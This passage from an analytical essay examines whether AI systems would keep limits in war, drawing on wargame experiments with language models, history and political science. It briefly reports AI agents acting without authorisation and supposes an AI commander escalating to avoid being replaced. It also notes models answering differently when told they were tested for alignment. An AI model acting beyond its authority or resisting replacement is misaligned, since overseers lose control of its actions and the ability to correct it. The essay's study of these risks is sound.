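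The third survey covered 117 members of the British Parliament, who are closer to the people who would have to decide. They gave almost the same chance of nuclear use for the human threat (38.5 per cent) as for the automated one (39.1 per cent), yet they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to explain to voters.

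These results show at most a modest advantage for automated threats, and they leave out the hardest part, which is checking that the threat is real. The researchers told all participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version that the system was switched on. A real government would have to find that out. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the version of the study published in January 2026, suggests that a state could support its claim with a demonstration, public statements or private messages. But a state that benefits from being believed also has a reason to bluff, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out in their August article.

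Leaders can bind themselves to threats without a machine. They can stake their reputation on a public warning, put forces on high alert, give junior commanders authority to fire, or station their own soldiers where an attack would kill them. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so a Russian invasion would probably involve British troops from the first day, and a British government would find it very hard to stay out. Everyone can see those troops and understand their purpose without reading any code. Unlike an automatic launcher, they leave a prime minister free to decide how far to go.

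Automated threats of retaliation could help preserve limits in war, but they could also break them. If each side knew that bombing a city would certainly bring retaliation, neither would have much reason to bomb first. But a machine bound to retaliate would also do so after an attack made by mistake. The limit on poison gas survived several mistakes because commanders chose to overlook them.

A threat also needs less proof than a promise. Suppose a state would lose 10 units of value by backing down in a crisis and 1,000 in a nuclear strike. It should back down if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the threat is real. Now suppose the state could gain 10 by taking its forces off alert, but would lose 1,000 if the enemy's promise of restraint were false. It should stay on alert unless it is more than 99 per cent sure of the promise. Imperfect inspection could therefore make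 AI threats effective long before it made AI promises safe to rely on.

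## Could AI match force to a limited aim, and would the enemy read it correctly?

An enemy that cannot verify a promise of restraint can still see where the bombs fall. Governments have often tried to show their limits through calibrated force, which is chosen to achieve a stated aim while staying below a given threshold. Some researchers expect machines to calibrate force better than people, because machines can take in more information and do not get angry.

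Suppose a state has spared its enemy's cities and now wants to delay an army by destroying a bridge at the edge of a city. For the limit to hold, the state has to hit only the bridge, predict what destroying it will do, and predict how the enemy will interpret the attack. The state could fail at any of these steps. The bombs could land on a hospital. They could hit the bridge but also cut a water main under it, leaving the city without clean water. Or the bridge could fall as planned, and the enemy could mistake the strike for the start of an assault on the city.

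Better aim helps little if the enemy is likely to misunderstand the attack. Suppose the state hits only the bridge 95 per cent of the time. When it does, its forecast of the effects is right 80 per cent of the time, and when the forecast is also right, the enemy reads the attack as intended 60 per cent of the time. All three go right in about 46 per cent of cases. Perfect aim would raise that to 48 per cent, but it would rise to 61 per cent if the enemy read the attack correctly 80 per cent of the time.

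### Robots without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its commander can have it wait. Arkin's paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) adds that robots will have better sensors, combine information faster, feel no anger or panic, and report crimes by the soldiers they work with.

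He also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. Arkin's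 standard for robots is that they behave better than these troops, even if imperfectly.

Arkin, however, compares real soldiers with robots that nobody had built. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wrote that machines could outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations alongside human troops. He supported a moratorium on deploying such machines until they met international standards.

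Enemies would also adapt. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas argued that the software would depend on assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could invalidate on the day of battle. An army facing robots that spare civilians would have a similar reason to dress its soldiers as civilians, though that trick works on human troops too.

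Arkin's argument is about soldiers, but in Morrow's data governments were responsible for most of the worst violations. A perfectly obedient robot would carry out a government's unlawful orders. A disobedient one would also be dangerous. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had done things they weren't authorised to do. Limits in war also apply to what a commander's forces may do, so an agent like this could break one without any government having decided to.

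### What three models chose to bomb

Accurate weapons do not protect civilians if the decision-maker chooses to target them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 would choose. In each run, one model played all six governments in a fictional crisis, in which Oceana had just launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland and the other four had to decide how to respond. The crisis lasted 14 days, and each government could take up to three actions a day from a list of 30.

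Half of the actions were strikes, with five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both armies and civilians, and attacking them can be lawful. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Attacking those breaks the legal principle of distinction, which requires armies to tell military targets from civilian ones. The descriptions made the consequences plain, so a model that chose one did not hit civilians by mistake. Each model played 30 runs, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

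| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The region made no significant difference to how often the models attacked civilians. LLaMA clearly attacked them more often than Gemini did, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions, though a single strike on a hospital can be enough to end a limit. If every government used all its actions, a run contained 252, and civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's.

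Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each kind of strike would kill, by averaging the deaths in three of the deadliest attacks of that kind since 2015. The estimates run from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. They are deliberately high and useful only for comparing the models' choices.

All three models became more violent towards civilians as the crisis went on.

| | Days 1–4 | Days 5–9 | Days 10–14 |
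|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, all models | 2.5% | 10.9% | 25.3% |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, LLaMA-3.1 | 6.7% | 15.3% | 47.3% |
| Average estimated deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, all models | 16.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

This looks like a limit weakening under pressure, and it is a reason not to judge a model by its first few decisions. But the daily briefing stated which of the 14 days it was, which revealed when the crisis would end. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive under a deadline in Payne's tournament, and the same may have happened here. Repeating the experiment without announcing the last day would help show whether it did.

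Drinkall acknowledges that the list may have encouraged aggression because half of it was strikes. The briefing also described Eastland's decisions as shaped by "urgency, anger" and the need to restore deterrence, so a model with no anger of its own was instructed to act for an angry government. This is a problem for both the experiment and Arkin's hope, because real governments at war are often angry and would write the machine's instructions.

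No people played the game, so it cannot show that the models were worse than human leaders. Human conduct in real wars is a low standard for comparison. Almost every pair of enemies in Morrow's data had violations against civilians, though individual soldiers committed many of them.

### Forecasts and judgement

Two rules on the use of force seem well suited to a machine that works with probabilities. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Last resort permits war only when no reasonable alternative remains. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) describes a similar test in the law of self-defence, which is whether the attacked state has any reasonably available alternative to force.

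Both rules require forecasts, and people forecast badly under pressure. Deeks, Lubell and Murray note in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018) that machine learning can predict likely outcomes and compare the risks of different options. Erica Harper, head of research at the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, suggested in 2024 that a system combining detailed battlefield information with the whole body of law could assess proportionality more precisely than people can.

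A system might predict that bombing the bridge would kill five civilians and have a 70 per cent chance of delaying the enemy army by three days, but someone must still decide whether the delay is worth five lives. Lindsay makes the same point with a weather forecast, which gives the chance of rain but leaves people to decide whether carrying an umbrella is worth the bother. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could decline if armed forces substitute probabilities for the judgements the law requires.

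To judge whether war is a last resort, a leader also has to estimate what another month of diplomacy would achieve, and once the war starts nobody can find out whether the estimate was right. An AI would therefore have little evidence to learn from, though human leaders have the same problem.

The fullest reply to the optimists is *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), by the military ethicist Neil Renic. It examines two other principles from the just-war tradition, a long-running debate about when and how war can be morally justified. The first is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is that it should avoid limited strikes likely to escalate. Renic chose these two because they seem better suited to probabilistic reasoning than any other just-war principles. If AI judges even these badly, it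 is unlikely to do well on proportionality or last resort.

Renic accepts that humans have a dismal record of predicting wars. In February 2022, for example, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he doubts that more data would make predictions reliable, because success means something different in every war. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck also affect the outcome, and nobody can measure them well. In Libya in 2011, an AI system would have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory over Gaddafi's forces, but the country fell apart afterwards.

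He worries more that AI will encourage leaders to treat war as a technical problem and stop asking what they are fighting for. He also expects it to strengthen action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing, which he illustrates with goalkeepers who dive for penalties when they could stay put. He cites a report that Israeli personnel using Lavender, an AI system that generated targets in Gaza, often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing.

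Renic is persuasive about the limits of forecasting, but most of those limits apply to people too. NATO's leaders, deciding without AI, overlooked what would follow victory in Libya. A leader could ask an AI system about the aftermath as easily as about the battle. Renic's argument needs evidence that leaders decide worse with AI than without it, but he does not compare the two. Lavender shows that people can approve a machine's suggestions carelessly, but the officers in charge could have required longer reviews.

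### A message to Hanoi

Even if a leader aims well and forecasts the damage correctly, the enemy has to understand what the leader intends. In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that lasted until the end of October 1968. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to slow the flow of troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam, and to persuade the leaders in Hanoi that their country would suffer more and more if they kept supporting the insurgency in the South.

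The campaign was an attempt at calibrated force. Johnson and his advisers approved many of the targets themselves. The first strikes hit the southern part of North Vietnam, and later ones moved gradually north. For a long time the centre of Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and a strip along the Chinese border were off limits. The bombing was meant to show that the United States could do much more harm but would stop if Hanoi changed course.

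In May 1965 Johnson paused the bombing for several days to see whether Hanoi would respond. The American embassy in Moscow delivered a note explaining the pause to the North Vietnamese embassy, which sent it back, apparently unopened. Hanoi publicly dismissed the pause as a trick. A 37-day pause that winter also failed to bring about negotiations, and North Vietnam sent more soldiers south in 1966 than in 1965.

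Many of the bombs dropped on North Vietnam missed, and some killed civilians. American planners overestimated what the damage would do. The country had little industry to lose and received most of its weapons from China and the Soviet Union. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South.

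How Hanoi read the message is less clear. American generals argued that gradual bombing looked like weakness. Hanoi may instead have understood the threat and decided that uniting Vietnam was worth enduring the bombing. Either way, American leaders expected the bombing to push Hanoi to negotiate, but Hanoi took it as a reason to hold out. Renic, drawing on earlier historians, blames the Americans for failing to grasp North Vietnamese determination and for relying on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics rather than on Vietnamese history and culture.

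The same restraint seems to have worked better on China. In the Korean War, China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to fight when American forces approached its border. In the Vietnam War, it sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but kept its infantry out of the fighting. Fear of a wider war probably mattered on both sides, but the limits on targets helped to show Beijing that the United States was not trying to destroy North Vietnam. Matching force to a limited aim can therefore keep a war limited without achieving that aim.

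An AI adviser might have warned Johnson that the bombing would fail, but people gave that warning too. Pentagon war games in 1964 had suggested that bombing would not make Hanoi give in, and the administration went ahead anyway. An AI fed the same statistics as Johnson's staff might also have been less sceptical than the war games' players. Even if it had read everything Hanoi published, it could not have learned how much Hanoi's leaders were prepared to lose, because they had every reason to exaggerate. The current models in Payne's tournament also sometimes badly misjudged their opponents.

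Using machines could make the message harder for the enemy to read. Lindsay argues that war partly tests how much each side is willing to suffer, and that sending robots reveals nothing about this. An enemy may not be able to tell whether a state is using robots because they work best or because it fears casualties. To find out, it could attack civilians, spread the war to places without robots, or prolong it to see who tires first. Each of these could break a limit that the robots had kept.

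Accuracy can also make a mistake look deliberate. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with precision-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency but had the wrong location. The Chinese government rejected this explanation, and many people in China doubted that such an advanced military could make such a simple error. As an AI-directed force became more accurate, its enemies might be less willing to forgive its mistakes.

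### When force becomes cheap

If machines made force exact and spared their own side's soldiers, states might use force more often. Lindsay expects this kind of fighting to produce more drawn-out conflicts and more suffering for civilians, even when the machines win their battles. Harper thinks an AI forecast might have discouraged a war like Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which she attributes partly to Saddam Hussein's grievances over debt and territory. But she also thinks an expansionist government could use the same forecasts to find wars it would win.

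A longer war gives a limit more chances to fail. If each month of war carries a 1 per cent chance that some limit collapses, the total risk over a year is about 11 per cent. If AI halved the monthly risk but the war lasted three years, the total would be about 17 per cent. The real increase might be smaller, because Morrow found that the risk of a first violation falls sharply after the opening weeks. More frequent wars would raise the risk, since each one would bring those dangerous weeks again.

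Lindsay supports his prediction mostly by reasoning, and his only evidence is signs of this pattern in American drone campaigns. People flew those drones from a safe distance, so governments can use force at little risk to their own people without AI, and a ban on AI decision-makers would not remove the temptation. Writing in 2023, he expected AI to be most useful in routine work such as logistics and to struggle with the uncertainty of battle. Models have become much more capable since then, but his argument about resolve does not depend on how capable they are, because even if machines fought perfectly, the enemy would not learn how many of its own people the government using them was willing to lose.

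## Would AI decision-makers be free of domestic pressure to escalate?

Governments at war also have to answer to people at home. On 9 January 1917 Germany's emperor, generals and ministers decided to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. They knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. "We count upon war with America," Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg had noted the day before. Congress declared war in April, and Germany was defeated the following year.

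In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) explain Germany's decision as a gamble by rulers who expected to lose power unless they won. An AI system has no throne, party or career to protect, so it might have judged the decision only by its effect on Germany. Whether AI systems would have this advantage in practice depends on how domestic politics pushes leaders past limits, and on whether the same pressure could affect an AI system in some other way.

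### Gambling to stay in power

By late 1916 Germany's leaders thought they were losing. The landowners, industrialists and officers who dominated the country had refused to share power with the growing working class. They planned to reward workers for their sacrifices with conquered land, and to make the enemy pay for the war so that they would not have to raise taxes. They feared that a peace without such gains would bring revolution. British leaders could offer workers political reform instead, and in 1918 Parliament more than doubled the electorate. Britain's peace terms also called for the removal of Prussia's "military caste", so Germany's rulers could expect to lose power if they accepted them.

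Suppose settling now would leave a country 20 points worse off. Breaking a limit offers a 20 per cent chance of a victory worth 40 points and an 80 per cent chance of a heavy defeat that loses it 60. On average the country loses 40 points by gambling, twice what it would lose by settling. But if its leader would lose office after either a settlement or a heavy defeat, gambling gives him his only chance of staying, which is 20 per cent. He would gain from gambling even if the chance of victory were 1 per cent.

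A leader would settle if he could stay in office after a small defeat. He might also settle if a heavy defeat meant prison or death as well as the loss of office. If he values staying in office at 100 and the extra punishment at −30, and fighting on gives him a 20% chance of keeping office and an 80% chance of heavy defeat, then fighting on is worth −4 to him (20 minus 24). Settling is worth 0, because he loses office but avoids the extra punishment.

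In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader stays in power if more than half of a group of supporters back him, and each supporter is more likely to do so if the war goes well. With 200 supporters, each 45 per cent likely to back him, he has about an 8 per cent chance of keeping his majority. If he switches to a riskier strategy that is equally likely to lower each supporter's chance of backing him to 35 per cent or raise it to 55 per cent, his chance of keeping his majority rises to about 46 per cent, although the average result of the war is the same. A leader who starts at 55 per cent should refuse a similar gamble, because it would cut his chance from about 92 per cent to 54 per cent.

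*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) offers an earlier explanation, based on the fact that leaders know more about a foreign war than their citizens do. Citizens who cannot check a leader's decisions have to judge him by results, which can make a gamble attractive to him. Goemans and Fey show that this incentive can exist even when everyone is fully informed, because citizens cannot credibly promise to keep a leader who has lost. If they are right, publishing an AI's honest forecasts would not remove the incentive.

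The type of government also affects whether a country keeps fighting a losing war. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that democracies tend to leave such wars to appease the public, and dictatorships because they fear their internal enemies. Mixed regimes, which exclude much of the population from power but contain several competing groups, see little risk in fighting on.

Goemans and Fey chose the German case deliberately and say that it cannot replace a test on many wars. The motive is also partly open to dispute, because the navy promised to weaken Britain before American troops could arrive, and a patriotic leader who believed this might have taken the same risk without fearing for his position. If such gambles were common, Morrow should also have found more limits that were first seriously broken late in a war.

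An AI can have the doomed leader's reason to gamble without his fear. If it is told to win, and its instructions treat every defeat as equally bad, it too must choose between a 20 per cent chance of success and none. GPT-5.2 took this kind of gamble in Payne's race for mineral rights, where the loser got nothing. An AI told to minimise the country's expected losses would settle in the example above. Replacing the leader with an AI therefore helps only if its instructions do not recreate his incentives.

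### Pressure from generals and advisers

Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed unrestricted submarine warfare, which he called an all-or-nothing gamble. In December 1916 Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, told him that it was the only way to end the war quickly. A member of parliament wrote in his diary that Bethmann Hollweg would soon lose the chancellorship unless he gave in. He gave in, but the generals still helped force him out in July 1917.

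Saunders (2024) argues in *The Insiders' Game* that insiders such as advisers, legislators and military officials constrain democratic leaders' decisions about war more than voters do. In a 2024 talk at Brookings, a Washington research organisation, she said that leaders speak first to these insiders and that this produces a "hawkish bias" in American decisions to use force. Presidents have started, continued and expanded wars they did not expect to win. A president who wants to pass laws at home may find it easier to give the generals part of what they want than to oppose them in public.

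One of her examples is Barack Obama's decision in 2009 to send more soldiers to Afghanistan. The American commander there had asked for about 40,000, and Obama approved 30,000 although public support for the war was falling. Burrows (2025) notes that Obama's priority was domestic reform, and thinks he missed a chance to wind down the war.

It is hard to tell how much the pressure on Obama mattered, because he had promised during his campaign to put more effort into Afghanistan. Sending more soldiers also does not necessarily cross a limit. And insiders sometimes protect limits, as the British chiefs of staff did when they resisted using gas in 1944. The pressure depends on what the armed services want, and an AI adviser that relied on their reports and plans would be subject to some of it too.

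### The price of backing down

Public threats can also make it harder for leaders to back down. Voters may think a leader weak or incompetent if he threatens force and then backs down, and political scientists call this domestic political damage an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a confrontation in which leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the confrontation continues.

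For example, a leader who would lose 10 by giving up a disputed port and 15 by fighting for it would rather give it up. Once backing down would also lose him more than 5 in support, he would rather fight. If both leaders pass that point before either realises the other will not yield, they go to war over something neither originally thought worth fighting for.

In 1898 Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile that a French expedition had occupied. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence, which made it harder for him to retreat, and France withdrew. Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that the British public and hard-line ministers were already demanding strong action, while Salisbury was inclined to be more flexible. Those demands, rather than an audience cost created by the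 publication, explain both why he published and why Britain stood firm.

The best evidence for audience costs comes from surveys. The political scientist Michael Tomz found in 2007 that people disapproved of hypothetical leaders who failed to carry out a threat, even after he accounted for their own views on the policy. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that in Tomz's results audience costs were larger when a country backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no evidence that presidents could increase these costs with displays of force before the fighting. If these results are right, audience costs would be greatest during a war, when leaders have to decide whether to keep to its limits.

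Snyder and Borghard doubt that real voters behave like survey respondents, because a survey draws attention to the broken threat. In crises since 1945, they found hardly any evidence of audience costs, the punishment leaders face at home for backing down from a threat. Leaders usually keep their threats vague, and voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said. By their account, a democratic government backed down after a clear threat in the Suez crisis of 1956, and its public did not punish it.

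Defenders of audience cost theory reply that leaders avoid making threats that would be politically damaging to abandon, so the most damaging retreats never happen. A retreat also doesn't prove that the audience cost was small. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a country may accept a large audience cost if it expects the resulting peace to last.

Snyder and Borghard found a few cases in which audience costs, the political penalty for backing down from a threat, played a secondary role. In all of them, the public was already hawkish before the leader made any threat. A leader whose voters want him to bomb the enemy's cities is under pressure to do so whether or not he has threatened to.

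### Biases that favour hawks

A leader can lean towards war even without political pressure. In their 2007 article *Why Hawks Win*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that common biases in human judgement mostly make hawkish advice more persuasive than it should be. One such bias is a willingness to take risks to avoid a certain loss. Offered a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, most people choose the gamble, although it loses $900 on average. A leader facing a small but certain defeat may fight on for the same reason, even if his hold on office is secure.

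People also tend to blame an enemy's hostile acts on his character rather than his circumstances, and to assume that he knows they mean well. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of the American-led advance through North Korea towards the Chinese border in 1950. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China had no reason to see the advance as a threat, but China sent its army into the war.

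The evidence for these biases comes mainly from experiments on individuals. It is much harder to show that a bias decided a particular war. Acheson may have been biased, or he may have had poor information about Chinese intentions. Kahneman and Renshon also accept that hawks are sometimes right.

Language models may share these biases because they learn from human writing. In Payne's tournament, models mistook each other's accidents for deliberate aggression, though nothing in the game indicated that they were accidents. But an AI adviser could explain how an advance looked from Beijing without the career risk a junior official might face.

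### How much weight models give to public support

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested how public support affects a model's decisions about war. Chupilkin told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that it was the leader of a nuclear-armed power and asked how willing it was, from 0 to 100, to order an invasion. The five scenarios resembled recent or possible wars, such as an attack on a self-governing island and an air campaign to protect civilians.

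He gave each of seven facts about the war two possible values, which made 128 combinations. He ran every combination 100 times in each of the five scenarios, for a total of 64,000 answers. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each fact changes the answer. The table shows the average effects across the scenarios.

| Fact | Change | Effect on willingness to invade |
|---|---|---|
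| Domestic support | From 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Probability of quick victory | From at most 30% to at least 70% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | From limited to universal | −8.9 |
| The invader's military deaths | From at most 1,000 to at least 10,000 | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | From at most 2% of GDP to at least 5% | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | From at most 5,000 to at least 10,000 | −5.7 |
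| Window of opportunity | From stable for a year to closing soon | +1.1 |

The average willingness was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Public support and the chance of victory had the largest effects on the model's answers, but the sizes of the effects depend partly on the levels Chupilkin chose. Civilian deaths might have had a larger effect if they had risen tenfold, as military deaths did, instead of doubling.

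The costs of war had a larger effect when public support was high. Heavy military losses lowered the model's willingness by 10.4 points when support was high and by 4.8 when it was low. Chupilkin contrasts this with the usual view that leaders worry less about casualties when the public is behind them. But the model's willingness was already low when support was low, so it had less room to fall.

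He repeated one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, with four other models. The results varied more than his description of them as remarkably consistent suggests. Public support was the largest factor for only two of the five models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. International condemnation had a larger effect on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.0. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, a closing window of opportunity mattered slightly more than public support, and a high chance of victory made the model less willing to invade. Average willingness to invade ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

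These models are old, and public support seems to affect newer ones less. In the 2026 experiment with 20 models, Chupilkin measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each model's answers varied. A high chance of success raised willingness by 1.14, high domestic support raised it by 0.60, and many civilian deaths lowered it by 0.81. When he told the models they were being tested for alignment, the effect of domestic support fell to 0.30. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because they used different scenarios and the second described each fact only as "high" or "low".

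Neither experiment shows that a model fears losing office. The models may have considered public opinion because consent matters in deciding whether to go to war, or because a war with public support is easier to sustain. They may also have been imitating leaders, since the prompts told them to act as one. A test for fear of losing office would change only whether the leader would fall from power, and Chupilkin did not run that test. But whatever its reason, a model that recommends war more readily when the public wants it would pass public pressure on in its advice.

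### How pressure would reach the machine

A leader with an AI adviser still has the same incentives. Germany's leaders already had warnings in 1916, and an AI's forecast would have added one more. The interior minister, Karl Helfferich, predicted catastrophe that August, and the ambassador in Washington repeatedly warned that the United States would enter the war. The leader also decides what to ask. In the earlier example, an honest adviser would recommend breaking the limit if asked for the best chance of victory, but settling if asked what was best for the country.

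An AI delegate acts within limits that politicians can change. An AI controlling a German submarine might have followed the rules on merchant ships more carefully than a human crew. But on 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders changed those rules, and from 1 February an AI that obeyed orders would have sunk ships without warning.

A government can also replace a system whose advice it dislikes. Hindenburg and Ludendorff had to overcome a chancellor with his own reputation and supporters, and they could not do it secretly. Officials might switch to a more aggressive model, or rewrite the current one's instructions, without telling the public. Companies competing for military contracts would then have a reason to supply systems that gave the advice officials wanted.

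An AI commander would be fully free of the fear of losing office only if nobody could dismiss it. If people could replace it and it had learned to value staying in control, defeat would threaten it much as it threatened Germany's rulers. Making it impossible to replace would remove that incentive to escalate, but nobody could then correct it.

### Politics also restrains leaders

Domestic pressure can also restore limits. On 31 March 1968, amid growing opposition to the Vietnam War, President Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam and announced that he would not seek re-election. An AI commander that did not need votes would not have faced that pressure.

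But this restraint was unreliable. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, sent American troops into Cambodia in 1970, and Congress responded by banning the use of funds for American ground troops there. In 1972 Nixon mined the harbour of Haiphong, which Johnson had not done. Saunders cites the later stages of the war as an example of presidents escalating despite strong public opposition. Goemans argues that democracies tend to leave losing wars, which suggests that voters do restrain their leaders, though in Vietnam this took years.

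In Chupilkin's results, high public support raised GPT-4o-mini's willingness to invade by about 26 points, and low support reduced it by the same amount. A model trained to ignore public opinion might resist a public demanding revenge, but it would also ignore one that wanted the war to end.

Audience costs may also help leaders make believable promises. Fearon's analysis suggests that democracies can signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. A prime minister who publicly promised to spare enemy cities might lose support at home for bombing them, which could give the enemy some reason to believe the promise. An AI commander with no voters would have to make its promises believable in some other way, such as by allowing inspections.

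If Snyder and Borghard are right that voters rarely punish leaders for abandoning threats, any advantage human leaders gain from answering to voters may be small. But their study doesn't cover promises, which voters might treat differently.

Removing domestic politics would probably help most when a government is losing a war, fears for its survival and is tempted to gamble. It would be most dangerous when a government is easily beating an enemy that cannot retaliate, because the government's own voters, legislators and officials may be the only people able to restrain it.

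## Would machine speed break limits before anyone could repair them?

Voters, legislators and officials can restrain a government only if its decisions take long enough for them to object. Limits in war also depend on time, because an apparent breach may need to be investigated or explained before the other side retaliates. Commanders in the Second World War had time to investigate the mustard gas used in Poland and to explain the gas leak at Anzio. Machines that answered an apparent attack within a second would leave no time for either. But they would also punish real breaches sooner, which should discourage cheating, and they might make fewer mistakes.

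### One exchange, step by step

Suppose two navies are sinking each other's drones but sparing ships with people on board. A warship's sensors register a flash, possibly a missile launch, beside an enemy drone. The warship's navy has to work out what happened and who was responsible, then choose a response and carry it out.

When a sensor indicates an attack, a human crew can doubt the reading and look again or wait for the radar. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give examples of what a machine might mistake for an attack, such as sun glint that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden move by the enemy or a malfunction. Machines already do much of the detection work. According to Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, automated systems would probably combine and process data from several sensors before a warning of a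 missile launch over the Korean Peninsula reached a human decision-maker.

If the missile is real, somebody has to decide whether the enemy meant to fire it. The drone that fired it may have malfunctioned, or a junior officer may have exceeded his orders. People usually need hours or days to find out, by comparing reports, intercepting messages or asking the other side. A machine that retaliates at once in effect treats the launch as deliberate. A paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication, argues that machine errors can cause escalation, especially when the enemy takes them for deliberate acts.

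The warship could then ignore the missile, sink the drone or attack the crewed ship that controls it. Only the last would break the limit. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that people can follow vague orders such as to defend themselves without starting a war. He is not sure AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, though he allows that they might.

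Finally, an order has to reach the people who fire, and some of them may question it. Afterwards the enemy can still apologise. If machines handle all four steps on both sides, one side's system may respond to the flash and the enemy's system may retaliate before any person hears about the flash.

Some fast reactions don't endanger limits. Navies have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because people cannot react quickly enough to incoming missiles, and shooting down a missile harms nobody on the other side. The risk rises when a machine is also allowed to attack whatever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some systems can already fire automatically at the source of incoming fire.

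### Two alarms in 1983

The best-known example of human delay is Stanislav Petrov's. In September 1983 he was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. According to Scharre, Petrov knew that new Soviet equipment often failed, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50 per cent, but he told his superiors the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

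In a NATO exercise that November called Able Archer, forces loaded dummy nuclear warheads onto aircraft. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, Soviet intelligence could not tell that the warheads were fake, and Soviet forces prepared real ones. An American general, Leonard Perroots, recommended that the United States not load real warheads in return, and the exercise ended without war.

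In both cases waiting helped because more evidence arrived or because the cause of the alarm stopped. In Petrov's case, the radar stations could not have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon, and a faster computer would not have made that happen sooner. A machine that reacted immediately to the satellites would have acted on worse evidence than he had, but one instructed to wait for the radar could have done what he did.

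The two cases do not prove that people are more careful than machines. Brookings warns against assuming that humans will always hold back, and accepts that a very good AI might also have recommended restraint. A different officer might have reported Petrov's alarm as an attack, but his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited for the radar. Historians also disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to believing that Able Archer was cover for an attack. The cases are also subject to selection bias, since if either alarm had led to nuclear war, few people would be left to draw lessons from it.

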